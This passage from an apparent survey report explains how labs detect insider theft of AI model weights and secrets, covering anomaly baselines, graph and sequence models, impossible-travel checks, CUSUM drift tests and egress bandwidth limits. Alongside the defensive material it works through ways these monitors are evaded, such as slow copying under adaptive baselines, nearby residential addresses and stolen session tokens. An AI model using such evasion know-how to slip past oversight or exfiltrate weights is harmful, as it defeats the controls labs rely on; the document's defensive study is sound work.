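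In an independent experiment, Elsharkawy (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, staged 534 permission changes and related events in AWS and ranked them by how urgently an analyst should look at them. Adding details from CloudTrail raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.57 to 0.97, but a program produced the reference ranking, not analysts. Elsharkawy also had to drop the features for first-time actions and unusual times because their values never varied in the data. The experiment therefore supports using context from CloudTrail, but it gives only indirect evidence for learned baselines because it didn't test them.

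Sentinel calculates its baselines afresh each time it uses them. Microsoft lists a different history for each type of behaviour, in days:

| Behaviour | First time for this user | Uncommon for this user | Uncommon among peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, application or resource | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Country | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Device used to connect | 30 | 10 | 180 |
| Browser or internet provider | 30 | 10 | 30 |

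With these windows, a researcher who visits the same overseas office every four months would count as a first-time visitor each time. The ten-day history could be empty after a two-week holiday.

In the Microsoft blog post *Microsoft Sentinel’s AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics*, Shechter and Patil (2025) explain that Sentinel calculates peer groups dynamically and also considers what is common across the whole organisation. A first sign-in from an unusual location can be an anomaly at a tightly controlled company but not at one that relies on suppliers around the world. A lab with many remote staff would probably get fewer of these alerts, and a thief signing in from abroad would stand out less.

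Sentinel also has machine-learning rules with their own training periods. One trains on 14 days of VPN records to find unusually large downloads, and another trains on 21 days of CloudTrail records to find unusual numbers of AWS calls. Microsoft discontinued two other rules in March 2026 because of poor results. Sentinel's detection for data transfers from S3 covers uploads and copies, but its list of actions doesn't include GetObject, so it apparently wouldn't count the reads when a researcher downloads a checkpoint to her laptop.

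GuardDuty covers GetObject. According to AWS's *Finding details*, it profiles user identities, accounts and buckets, and labels past behaviour as frequent (daily to weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) or rare (less than once a month). To detect possible theft from S3, it counts read requests over 24 hours: those by one user or role on one bucket, those by that user or role on all buckets, and those by everyone on the one bucket. If researchers share a role, the first two counts may therefore combine their requests.

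These counts also don't measure file size. Copying the 800-gigabyte checkpoint took about 100,000 requests, but a tool that requested each 2-gigabyte file whole would need only 400.

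## How machine-learning models score cloud activity

A robust z-score judges one amount at a time. Machine-learning models can combine many measurements, follow the order of events, or learn which people normally use which files. Three families are common in research on cloud logs:

| Family | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | A table with one row per event, session or day, and one column per feature | How easily a row separates from the others |
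| Sequence model | An account's most recent events, in order | A probability for each possible next event |
| Graph model | A network of accounts and resources, joined by events | How well an account and a resource fit together |

Most of the evidence comes from universities, a security vendor and synthetic data. The rest comes from a system that Google, which trains large AI models, uses to monitor its own staff.

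### Isolation forests

An isolation forest takes a random sample of rows, picks a column at random and cuts the rows at a random value in that column. It keeps cutting each part until every row is alone, then starts again with a new sample, usually a hundred times or more. Unusual rows need fewer cuts because few others resemble them. The score is:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the row, and c is the expected average for the sample size. With samples of 256 rows, c is about 10.2, so a row that needs an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs 4 scores 0.76.

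The method can find unusual combinations that nobody thought to look for. For example, an account may often read 60 gigabytes in an afternoon and often make a few requests at 03:00, but reading 60 gigabytes at 03:00 would be unusual. One cut on the hour and another on the volume may isolate that event.

Published results vary widely. Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, gave an isolation forest eight features, including the reputation of the network address, the rate of calls and the number of failed logins. It reached a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 91.2%. But all 8,500 records were synthetic, and 15% of them were attacks. The researchers gave the model that share as a setting, although a SOC doesn't know what share of its own records are attacks. The labels came from ranges of a risk score that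 combines the same eight features with the forest's own output, so the test was partly circular. The researchers describe the results as indicative only.

Zou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, built a harder test, also partly synthetic, that includes harmless events that look alarming, such as a nightly backup. Their isolation forest had a precision of 50.4% and flagged 77% of the harmless cases. Since about 55% of the cases were anomalies, picking cases at random would have been slightly more precise. The comparison is a little unfair to the isolation forest, because it received only measurements such as processor and network use, while the explanation for a harmless spike was in the logs.

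### Sequence models

DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues published in 2017, made sequence models popular for logs. It replaces each log line with its event type and feeds the recent types into a neural network that keeps a running memory. The network estimates the probability of every possible next event. If the event that follows isn't among the few most likely, DeepLog flags it.

After a role assumption, a bucket listing and a file read, a model of this kind might assign a probability of 90% to another file read and 0.01% to StopLogging. Unlike the rarity scores described earlier, these probabilities depend on the events just before. Deleting a bucket may be routine at the end of a clean-up job but very odd straight after a login.

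Later models kept the idea but changed the neural network. Zou and colleagues collected the models' published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, on a public log from the Hadoop file system. LogAnomaly (2019) scored 95.0, LogBERT (2021) 82.3 and LogLLM (2024) 99.7. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would detect thieves, because the anomalies in that log are system failures and the normal entries come from software that repeats the same steps. A researcher's next command is much harder to predict. According to Pham, research on failures in cloud software has also mostly neglected event data such as API calls.

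A model given only event types can also miss the theft of a checkpoint. If someone copies the checkpoint in 100,000 requests, the model's best guess after ten file reads is that the next event will be another file read, so it would rate the theft among the most predictable sequences of the day.

### Graph models

A graph model treats each account and resource as a point and each event as a line between two points. It learns which lines to expect. Known attacks are too few to learn from, so the model usually trains by telling real events apart from made-up ones that pair an account with a resource at random.

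Google has used such a system, Facade, to look for insider threats since 2018. As Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain, one part of the model describes the employee through job type, managers, and the people they meet and review code with. Another part describes the resource through the people who opened it before. The anomaly score is the distance between the two descriptions. The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, ranking events this way is the same as ranking them by a ratio called lift:

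lift = P(person and resource together) / (P(person) × P(resource))

P(person) is the probability that a randomly drawn event is by someone with that job and those colleagues. If a design document accounts for 1 in 100,000 of all accesses but 1 in 100 of those by the team that wrote it, the lift for a team member is 1,000. If it accounts for only 1 in 10 million accesses by recruiters, their lift is 0.01, and Facade would give a recruiter's visit a high anomaly score. A document's rarity alone doesn't raise the score, which avoids one weakness of plain rarity scores.

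To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Analysts checking single events would have needed thousands of reviews a day to find most of the targets, so Facade ranked people by a week of activity. With ten investigations a day, or up to 140 in total, it found three or four of the fifteen simulated attackers. This result assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they investigate.

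Kantchelian and colleagues presented this work at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, in August 2026. The result is good for a company with over 100,000 employees, and it is the closest public evidence to what an AI lab needs. But Facade missed most of the attackers at that budget, and some of its limits would matter more at a lab. It can't flag an employee who steals files from their own project. It doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. It also ignores anything that more than 2,000 people open in a day, which at a large lab might include a shared code repository.

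### CrowdStrike's test on CloudTrail logs

In June 2026, Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike published the most detailed study of a graph model on cloud audit logs. They collected 60 days of CloudTrail records from each of five organisations, trained the model on the first 95% and tested it on the last 5%, roughly three days. This split is stricter than a random one because the model can't train on events that come after the ones it has to score.

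One model for scoring cloud activity is a temporal graph network, which keeps a memory for every account and resource. Each memory is a list of 256 numbers that summarises past events. For each new event, the network combines the memories of the account and the resource with those of their neighbours in the graph and the details of the event. It then produces a score between 0 and 1. Familiar events score near 1 and unfamiliar ones near 0, so a low score is suspicious. The network also updates the memories after each event, so it can adapt to new accounts and habits without retraining.

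The first version of the model, A, raised bursts of false alerts whenever an organisation created new resources. The researchers therefore added model B, which ignores the resource and scores only how normal the type of action is for the account. An event became an alert if it scored at most 0.5 on A and at most 0.75 on B. If an engineer who creates buckets every week created another, the event would score low on A but high on B, so it would not raise an alert.

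The researchers also accounted for intruders in the training data. They lowered the target score for events with errors such as "Access Denied" or with unlikely client programs, so that a burst of failed requests during training wouldn't teach the model that such bursts are normal.

For comparison, they wrote a rule-based detector that adds points when an event is rare for the account, causes an error or belongs to a burst of more than 50 events in five minutes. It raises an alert at 0.5 points. One cloud security expert then graded everything that either method had flagged. "Info" meant no apparent risk, and the other grades ran from low to critical. The last column counts every grade above "Info" as a real finding:

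| Organisation (test events) | Method | Alerts | Info | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (21,489) | Graph | 96 | 87 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9.4% |
| | Rules | 149 | 143 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 2 (24,357) | Graph | 79 | 76 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| | Rules | 127 | 127 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 (12,569) | Graph | 22 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 59.1% |
| | Rules | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
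| 4 (831,756) | Graph | 807 | 714 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.5% |
| | Rules | 2,578 | 2,517 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 5 (290,730) | Graph | 62 | 56 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7% |
| | Rules | 500 | 491 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |

The graph model was more precise at all five organisations and raised fewer alerts at four, which is an improvement for a SOC that has to read every alert. Over the three days, it raised about one alert an hour or fewer at four organisations and eleven an hour at the other.

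The headline claim is weaker. Nandan and colleagues report a ten-fold increase in findings of medium risk or higher, but the increase is from one event to ten, and seven of the ten came from a single organisation. At organisation 5, the rules found nine low-risk events and the graph model found six.

Of the ten events, the high and critical ones seem to have come from people using outside software to connect storage buckets to Windows as network drives, with some destructive requests. The medium ones came mostly from people changing or deleting logging policies from a browser. A SOC would want to know about both kinds, but none of the events was a confirmed attack, and careless employees may have caused them.

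The one medium finding that the graph model missed was a bucket deletion that somebody made by hand. The same account had just done several other things with that bucket, so the model scored the deletion as normal. It could miss the checkpoint copy for the same reason. The model's inputs don't include file names, byte counts or network addresses, so if a researcher who uses the weights bucket every day copied 800 gigabytes from it one evening, the copying would look like routine use.

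The comparison also has gaps. The researchers wrote the competing rules themselves and didn't test an isolation forest or any other standard model. They don't say whether the expert knew which method had raised each alert. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the events that neither method flagged, so the study can't show how many attacks each method missed.

Nandan and colleagues suggest that anyone deploying the model regularly check a random sample of unflagged events. Such checks are sensible but can't rule out rare attacks. If an analyst checks 300 events and finds none malicious, the true malicious share is probably below 1% (the "rule of three" gives 3/300 at 95% confidence). At organisation 4, 1% would be about 8,300 events. Planting known attacks, as Google did, is a more practical way to measure misses.

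### Ranking risky access policies

A model can also help decide which alerts or changes to look at first. Elsharkawy's October 2026 experiment tested this for changes to AWS permissions, using three models. The first used 15 features of the policy itself. The second used 28, adding details of the cloud environment. The third used 42, adding behaviour from CloudTrail, such as errors, the client program and whether the user had confirmed the login with a second factor.

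The design centred on 207 matched pairs. Both members of a pair had the same policy and environment, but one showed normal behaviour and the other suspicious behaviour. The full model ranked the suspicious member higher in 200 pairs. The policy-only model gave both members the same score in every pair because its inputs for them were identical.

These models add up points, so an analyst can see where a score comes from. In one pair of cases, someone attached an administrator policy to an account both times, and the starting value, policy and environment gave 17.03 points in each. In the first case, normal behaviour subtracted 0.71 points, for a total of 16.32. In the second, an unknown client program, no second login factor and a series of failed requests added 7.08, for a total of 24.11.

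The benefit was smaller in simulated review queues, which contained 30 high-priority cases:

| Cases reviewed | Found with policy only | With environment | With CloudTrail behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| First 25 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| First 50 | 23 | 30 | 28 |

An analyst with time for 50 reviews would have found slightly more suspicious activity if the model had not used the CloudTrail features. The formula behind the reference ranking uses login novelty and timing, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can recover the formula from related data. The model also tended to score suspicious activity too low when the actor deliberately spaced out their requests.

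### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for networks while organisations used so few. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to its training data, but an anomaly detector has to find activity that is unlike it. Errors are also unusually harmful in this field, because each false alert takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can be disastrous. They added that an analyst can't tell from an anomaly score what happened, that normal activity varies far more than researchers expect, and that there is little realistic data for testing.

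Stanford lecture slides that cite the paper suggest narrowing a detector's scope and preferring classification to a search for outliers. Facade and CrowdStrike's model partly follow this advice, since they are trained to separate real events from made-up ones. This solves the shortage of attack examples, but detection still relies on the assumption that an attack looks like an unlikely pairing of account and resource.

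The assumption can fail badly on real logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a red team was active. People logged in to machines that were new to them so often that the novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day. With false positives limited to 100 a day, the standard methods found none of the 169 attack cases. A version with a graph neural network raised one useful alert, on an account linked to 19 of them. The methods had only one log source and no tables linking identities, so a lab with better records might do better. But a lab where researchers constantly open each other's projects would also see a large number of harmless first-time events.

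Tuning doesn't solve the problem of new attacks either. In another experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the researchers wrote 26 types of attack and tuned their methods on the first 16. Tuned rules caught 85% of attacks of those 16 types and 22% of the rest. A tuned method that combined signals through a graph caught 97% and 30%. Rules and learned models therefore both do worse on new types of attack.

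Keeping false positives low can also mean missing anomalies, because some suspicious behaviour doesn't much change the numbers a statistical detector measures. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) reports that OpenSearch, a log-search product with a statistical anomaly detector, raised no false positives but missed 38 of 51 known anomalies. The rule-based product Wazuh missed 35.

Many studies of insider threats use the CERT set, a collection of synthetic employee logs. Its creators generated normal behaviour by sampling randomly from assumed probabilities. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this makes the simulated employees too predictable, so a detector raises fewer false positives in testing than it would in a real company. Even on this data, studies often report false positive rates around 1%, which would be far too high at Google.

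Newer work still relies on synthetic data. *Chimera* (2026) also attributes slow progress to a lack of realistic data, and uses language models to simulate the insiders. Zou and colleagues used language models to write much of their benchmark. Such data may be more varied than the CERT set, but its realism is hard to check without real logs for comparison.

Facade's test used real employees and real background activity, which makes it the strongest answer so far to the objection about data. Google released the model's code but can't share the logs, so outsiders can't repeat the test. To run a similar one, another lab would have to train the model on its own logs and stage its own attacks.

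## How impossible-travel detection works

Impossible-travel detection checks whether someone could have travelled between the locations of two sign-ins in the time between them, which doesn't require a trained model. If an account signs in from San Francisco and two hours later from Singapore, either somebody else is using it or one of the network addresses doesn't show where its user was. Most of the work goes into ruling out the second explanation. The evidence comes from Microsoft, a Norwegian telecoms company and academic studies, not from AI labs.

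### The calculation

The SIEM looks up both network addresses in a geolocation database, which assigns a latitude and longitude to each range of addresses. It then calculates the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, usually with the haversine formula:

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)

distance = 2R × arcsin(√a)

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude, Δ is the difference between the two places, and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. For San Francisco and Singapore, a is about 0.766 and the distance about 13,600 km. The last step is to divide by the time between the sign-ins:

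13,600 km / 2 hours = 6,800 km/h

A typical limit is 900 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. At that speed the trip would take at least 15 hours.

*Trackly* (2026) describes a small monitoring system that used this formula to flag 298 of 300 simulated impossible trips. That shows the arithmetic works, but not how often a flagged trip is an attack.

### Why the locations can be wrong

Geolocation databases are much less accurate for phones than for fixed connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones. A database gives one location to a whole range of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 km apart.

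An error of 200 km makes almost no difference to the Singapore example. But suppose a developer's laptop and phone sign in one minute apart from the same desk, and the database places the phone 200 km away:

200 km / (1/60 hour) = 12,000 km/h

A minimum distance, such as 500 km, prevents this false positive but not those caused by the largest location errors. Nabi and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of observations were assigned to the wrong country, but two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. One provider, MaxMind, publishes an accuracy radius with each location, but the true error exceeded that radius in 51% of cases.

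Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, used the speed of light to find wrong locations in IP geolocation databases. A signal in optical fibre travels about 204 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between a test device and an address takes 10 milliseconds, the address can be at most 1,020 km away. On one day in June 2026, this test disproved 2.3% to 10.6% of locations for IPv4, the older address format, and 15.2% to 29.5% for the newer IPv6. Both researchers work at IPinfo, whose database did best. Many of the addresses belonged to routers, which staff don't sign in from. For other IPv4 addresses, the test disproved only 1.1% to 3.1% of locations, though it can't detect small errors.

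Even a perfect geolocation database gives the location of the connection, which may differ from the person's. A developer in San Francisco can appear to be in Singapore as soon as she connects to her company's VPN gateway there. A cloud-hosted desktop has the same effect, because programs on it sign in from the data centre.

A phone abroad may still connect through its home carrier, so its sign-ins can appear to come from its home country. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, built 73 sample alerts modelled on real ones at a US university. In one false alarm, an account signs in from a fixed connection in London and a mobile connection in Miami, 54 minutes apart. The user is in London with an American phone. Roden and Layman chose the number of each type of alert for an experiment, so their data can't show which type is most common.

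Two devices can also make a real trip look too fast. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* gives the example of a phone in airplane mode that still appears connected to the office network while its owner travels. When the phone reconnects at the destination, the last office record is too recent for the owner to have travelled that far.

### How Microsoft filters travel alerts

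The simplest filter is a list of company networks. Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that monitors cloud services, normally ignores apparent travel between two addresses if both are on that list, according to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*. If only one is on the list, the product continues the check. So when a developer signs in from home and then through the company VPN, the product's other filters have to recognise the VPN.

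The product also learns which places the user and their colleagues normally sign in from. This can prevent false positives at companies with offices abroad. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) describes a session that came from a country new to the user but that the researchers judged harmless, partly because the employer had offices there.

Entra ID Protection, which assesses sign-ins to Microsoft's identity provider, combines several such detections. These are the most relevant ones in Microsoft's documentation:

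| Detection | What it looks for | Learning period | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical travel | Two distant sign-ins, at least one of which may be from an unusual place for the user | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first | Afterwards |
| Impossible travel, from Defender for Cloud Apps | Two activities too far apart for the time between them | 7 days | Afterwards |
| Unfamiliar sign-in properties | A new address, network, location, device or browser | At least 5 days | During the sign-in |

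A new developer may log in ten times within a day or two, which leaves very little history to learn from. Both travel detections also run too late to block the second sign-in.

Defender for Cloud Apps compares countries instead of cities so that small location errors don't cause alerts. It raises no alert for two places in the same country or in countries that share a border, so a thief in New York could use a San Francisco developer's account without triggering one. Read literally, this rule would also allow sign-ins from Oslo and Vladivostok within a minute of each other, because Norway borders Russia, even though the cities are more than 7,000 km apart.

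### Joining travel with other evidence

Even with these filters, Microsoft classes impossible travel as a "low-fidelity" detection that may not meet the standard for an alert. Microsoft turned the alert off by default from 28 May 2023, according to a copy of its *Configuration Change* (2023). The product still records each match as a "behavior", which can contribute to an alert if other signals support it. Microsoft's *Transform the way you investigate by using Behaviors & new detections* gives the example of impossible travel followed by a risky user creating an administrator account with wide powers.

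A refused second-factor prompt is also useful supporting evidence. If a developer rejects and reports a login prompt on her phone that she didn't request, someone else may have her password. Entra can compare the location of the device requesting a sign-in with that of the phone approving it. This may reveal a thief in Singapore who has tricked a developer in San Francisco into approving the request.

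A rule for a lab might combine the signals like this:

```
A  two sign-ins by one person
     distance is more than 500 km
     speed is more than 900 km/h
     neither address is a known VPN or cloud desktop
B  within 24 hours, at least one of:
     the later sign-in used a new device
     the person refused a second-factor prompt
     the new location downloaded an unusual volume of files

ALERT  if A and B
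```

At a lab with 2,000 staff, 40 sign-ins from new devices a day and 30 travel matches a day, about 30 × 40 / 2,000 = 0.6 people a day would have both by chance. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because some people take a spare laptop when they travel.

### Scoring the whole sign-in

Risk-based authentication replaces the speed limit with a score for the whole sign-in. If the score is too high, the service asks for further proof of identity or blocks access. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested this on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. For each feature, such as the network address or browser, their main model calculates:

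ratio = share of everyone's sign-ins with this value / share of this user's sign-ins with it

The model multiplies these ratios together. It then multiplies the result by the user's chance of being attacked, relative to how often they sign in. That last factor is the same for all the sign-ins below, so this invented example leaves it out:

| Sign-in | Country ratio | Browser ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
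| Home, usual browser | 70% / 99% = 0.71 | 10% / 80% = 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Singapore, usual browser | 2% / 0.1% = 20 | 10% / 80% = 0.125 | 2.5 |
| Singapore, rarely used browser | 2% / 0.1% = 20 | 10% / 1% = 10 | 200 |

The familiar browser makes the Singapore sign-in much less suspicious, as it would for a developer on a business trip. The real model also weights details within each feature. For the network address, the weights were 0.6 for the exact address, 0.3 for the network operator and 0.1 for the country.

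About 97% of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from a different country than the victim. Country is therefore a good signal for detecting mass password guessing, but a spy trying to steal model weights would have more reason to use an IP address near the victim.

The study's most relevant test used 87 account takeovers that Telenor's security team had confirmed. With a history of 12 logins, the model could detect 68 of them (78%) if the typical honest user had to give extra proof of identity about once every six logins. Detecting 72 (83%) required that user to give extra proof at more than half of logins. The sample leaves out any takeovers the security team missed, so the results may overstate how well the model works against careful intruders.

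The right threshold also depends on the service. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) followed 780 users for 1.8 years and found that small changes in configuration could greatly affect both security and convenience. Some large services have given location little weight. In tests reported in *Is This Really You?* (2020), Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud did not ask for another authentication factor when only the network address changed.

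### Attacks that involve no impossible trip

An attacker can evade impossible-travel alerts by appearing to be near the victim. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2023) reports that criminals do this by using residential network addresses.

Round-trip time, which is how long a signal takes to reach the user's device and return, can help indicate how far away the device is. A signal from San Francisco to Singapore and back needs at least 133 milliseconds in fibre, whatever country the IP address appears to be in. Wiefling and colleagues concluded that to fake the round-trip time, an attacker would need a device physically in the target area, not just a VPN there. But a slow connection can also cause a long delay, so the measurement works better as one feature in a score than as proof of distance.

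A stolen session is harder to detect. Malware can copy the login token that a browser or program keeps after a sign-in, and a thief can then use the token without entering a password or second factor. If the thief never signs in, a rule that compares sign-in locations has no second location to compare.

The SOC can instead apply the travel check to what the account does after signing in. If a temporary AWS key is used to read files in San Francisco and again in Singapore ten minutes later, CloudTrail records both IP addresses. Defender for Cloud Apps compares activities within a session, but its travel alerts don't cover non-interactive logins, in which a program renews access with a saved token.

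Entra has other detections for stolen sessions. One flags tokens with an unusual lifetime or from an unfamiliar location, although Microsoft warns that its low-risk and medium-risk alerts are more likely than normal to be false positives. Another flags sessions linked to a malicious proxy, a server that sits between the user and the real login page and can intercept passwords and tokens. Microsoft also advises looking more closely at non-interactive sign-ins with unfamiliar properties.

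Travel checks can't detect an employee who copies secrets from their usual desk, or someone who stays in a country where the lab forbids access and signs in only from there. Checking sign-ins against a list of permitted countries would catch the second case. Building-entry records are another check on location, but people can falsify them, as when a colleague scanned Google engineer Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

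### Programs that run in several places at once

The travel formula works only if each account belongs to one person, who is in one place at a time. A training job may run on a thousand servers in three regions that share one service account and all make requests in the same second, so the travel speed calculated from those requests is meaningless.

Cloud-run coding tools cause the same problem for personal accounts. A developer in San Francisco might ask such a tool to fix a bug, and the tool might use her credentials to fetch code while running in a data centre in Ireland. Her account would appear to be in both places at once. Defender for Cloud Apps suppresses some activity from cloud providers because that activity doesn't indicate a physical location. Such a broad filter could also hide a credential thief who rents a server from the same provider.

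For programs, the SOC can replace distance with a list of expected networks:

```
WHEN   someone uses the training job's credentials
AND    the request comes from outside the training cluster's network
ALERT
```

This rule would flag a stolen credential even if the thief were near the data centre. Microsoft has a similar alert for outside apps that users have allowed to access their accounts, which triggers when an app's activity comes from an unfamiliar internet provider.

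Workload identity makes the check more precise. Each program gets its own identity, and the platform running it issues short-lived credentials for a particular job. The SOC can then compare each request with the job's record. If the credentials appear on a different server or after the job has ended, someone may have copied them.

A coding tool or AI agent can have its own identity in the same way, so its requests don't count as travel by the developer and the SOC doesn't have to ignore all requests from a cloud provider. But for these tools, coming from an expected network is weaker evidence that a request is legitimate, because a vendor's customers may share the same addresses. If they do, a thief who used a stolen credential through the same tool would also appear on the expected network.

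## How bulk copying and unusual access by developers are detected

To catch an employee who copies secrets from their usual desk, the SOC has to check what the account read, where the data went and whether either fits the person's work. Three cases have reached the courts, so more of the evidence here comes from AI labs than it does for most other detections. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

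### Five signals

| Signal | Where the record comes from | What it can reveal | A common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes leaving a host | Flow logs, endpoint telemetry | Weights or datasets on their way out | Sending a dataset to a partner |
| Objects read | Data events | Someone collecting many small files | A script that opens everything in a folder |
| Repositories cloned (copied whole) | Source control | Someone gathering code from many projects | A new laptop |
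| First access to a project | Data events, document systems | Someone looking beyond their own work | A new assignment |
| Searches in documents and AI tools | The tool's own logs | Someone locating material before taking it | Curiosity |

Counting objects as well as bytes helps detect bulk copying of small files such as documents. Ten thousand design documents of 50 kilobytes each come to half a gigabyte, which wouldn't stand out in a developer's daily byte total, but opening that many different documents in a day would.

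When a developer clones many repositories, it is often useful to count how many are new to them. An engineer setting up a new laptop might clone 30 repositories in a morning, 28 of which she had worked in before. If she had never opened 25 of them, the new laptop would probably not explain the cloning.

Someone's first access to a project is a weak signal at a lab. If each of 2,000 staff opens one unfamiliar project a week, the SOC sees 400 first accesses every working day. The signal is more useful when a rule combines it with other signals, or when the project is in a closed compartment that few people have reason to enter.

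Searches are the earliest signal, appearing before any data has left, but AI tools make them harder to interpret. A single question to an internal assistant can make it open fifty documents and return a summary. If the assistant opens them with its own service account, comparing the employee's document access with their baseline shows nothing unusual. The tool therefore has to log who asked, what they asked and which documents it opened.

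### Why raw volume fails at a lab

Suppose a training cluster reads 40 terabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 2 terabytes. Someone uses it to copy a 2-terabyte set of weights to an outside server. How unusual that looks depends on what the SOC measures:

| Measurement | Normal day | Day of the theft | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the cluster reads | 40 TB ± 2 TB | 42 TB | 1 |
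| Finished weights read by evaluation jobs | 6 TB ± 0.5 TB | 8 TB | 4 |
| Data sent from the cluster to outside addresses | 5 GB ± 2 GB | 2,005 GB | 1,000 |

The theft is the same size in every row. In the first, it disappears into the day-to-day variation in training, while in the last it is about 400 times the normal traffic. (With real data, the robust z-score would be a safer measure.)

A baseline for each job can be even more precise, because the SOC can use the job scheduler's records to estimate roughly what a job should read. If a job trains on a 3-terabyte dataset and goes through it twice, it should read about 6 terabytes. If it reads 8, the SOC needs to find out why it read the extra 2. The SOC can also compare the files a job opens with its declared inputs. A training job that opens another team's finished checkpoint is suspicious regardless of how much it reads.

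Baselines by role compare each person's activity with what is normal for their job. An engineer who releases models may copy complete weights every week, while a policy researcher may never do so. These baselines can't catch a release engineer who makes one extra copy, so it is important to check where copies go. The engineer's normal copies all go to the same few serving clusters, which makes a copy to a personal storage account stand out even if its size is ordinary.

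Flow logs alone aren't enough for a destination baseline, since they may not distinguish the lab's own buckets from a thief's.

### Slow copying and the cumulative sum

A thief can also keep each day's copying small. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up small excesses until they become conspicuous:

S = max(0, S + x − mean − k)

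Here S is a running total that starts at zero, x is today's volume, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Each day, S grows by the amount x exceeds the mean plus k. It shrinks on days when x is below that level, but never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't offset later theft. The SIEM raises an alarm when S passes a limit.

Take a developer who reads 12 gigabytes a day on average, with k = 1.5 and a limit of 15. An intruder starts to take an extra 5 gigabytes a day through the account. Leaving out random variation:

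| Day | Volume (GB) | Added to S | S | Extra data taken so far (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 17 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 25 |

The alarm goes off on day five, after the intruder has copied 25 gigabytes. A fixed limit of 30 gigabytes a day would never trigger an alarm, because the intruder copies only about 5 gigabytes a day. After 400 days, the intruder would have all 2 terabytes.

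Random variation also causes false alarms. If the developer's volumes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 gigabytes, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per account about every 940 working days, or about two a day across 2,000 such accounts. Raising the limit from 15 to 21 cuts this to one or two a week, but increases the average time to detect the 5-gigabyte theft from about five days to about seven. That seems a good trade, although real download records would cause more false alarms than this estimate.

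Slower thefts take much longer to detect. The test with the original limit takes about 86 days on average to detect an extra 1 gigabyte a day. This delay hardly matters for model weights, since copying 2 terabytes at that rate would take more than five years. But a thief could copy a folder of training recipes in one day, well before the test would typically detect it.

The mean also has to stay fixed during the test. Suppose an intruder takes an extra 3 gigabytes a day. With a fixed mean, S passes 15 on day 11. If the SIEM instead updates the mean daily with a 14-day half-life, the extra copying raises the mean, so S peaks at about 10 after two weeks and never triggers an alarm.

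An insider can also avoid the alarm by doing less of their normal work. If the developer reads 7 gigabytes for the job and 5 for themselves, the total is still 12. Only a separate count for the sensitive files would show the change. An honest developer whose new project needs an extra 5 gigabytes a day will also trigger the alarm on day five.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Detection helps only if the theft lasts long enough for someone to respond. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stricter safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. They included early versions of "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Weights are so large that a low limit makes copying them slow, and a thief who tries to go faster creates unusual traffic that the system can block.

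The time to send 2 terabytes depends directly on the limit:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

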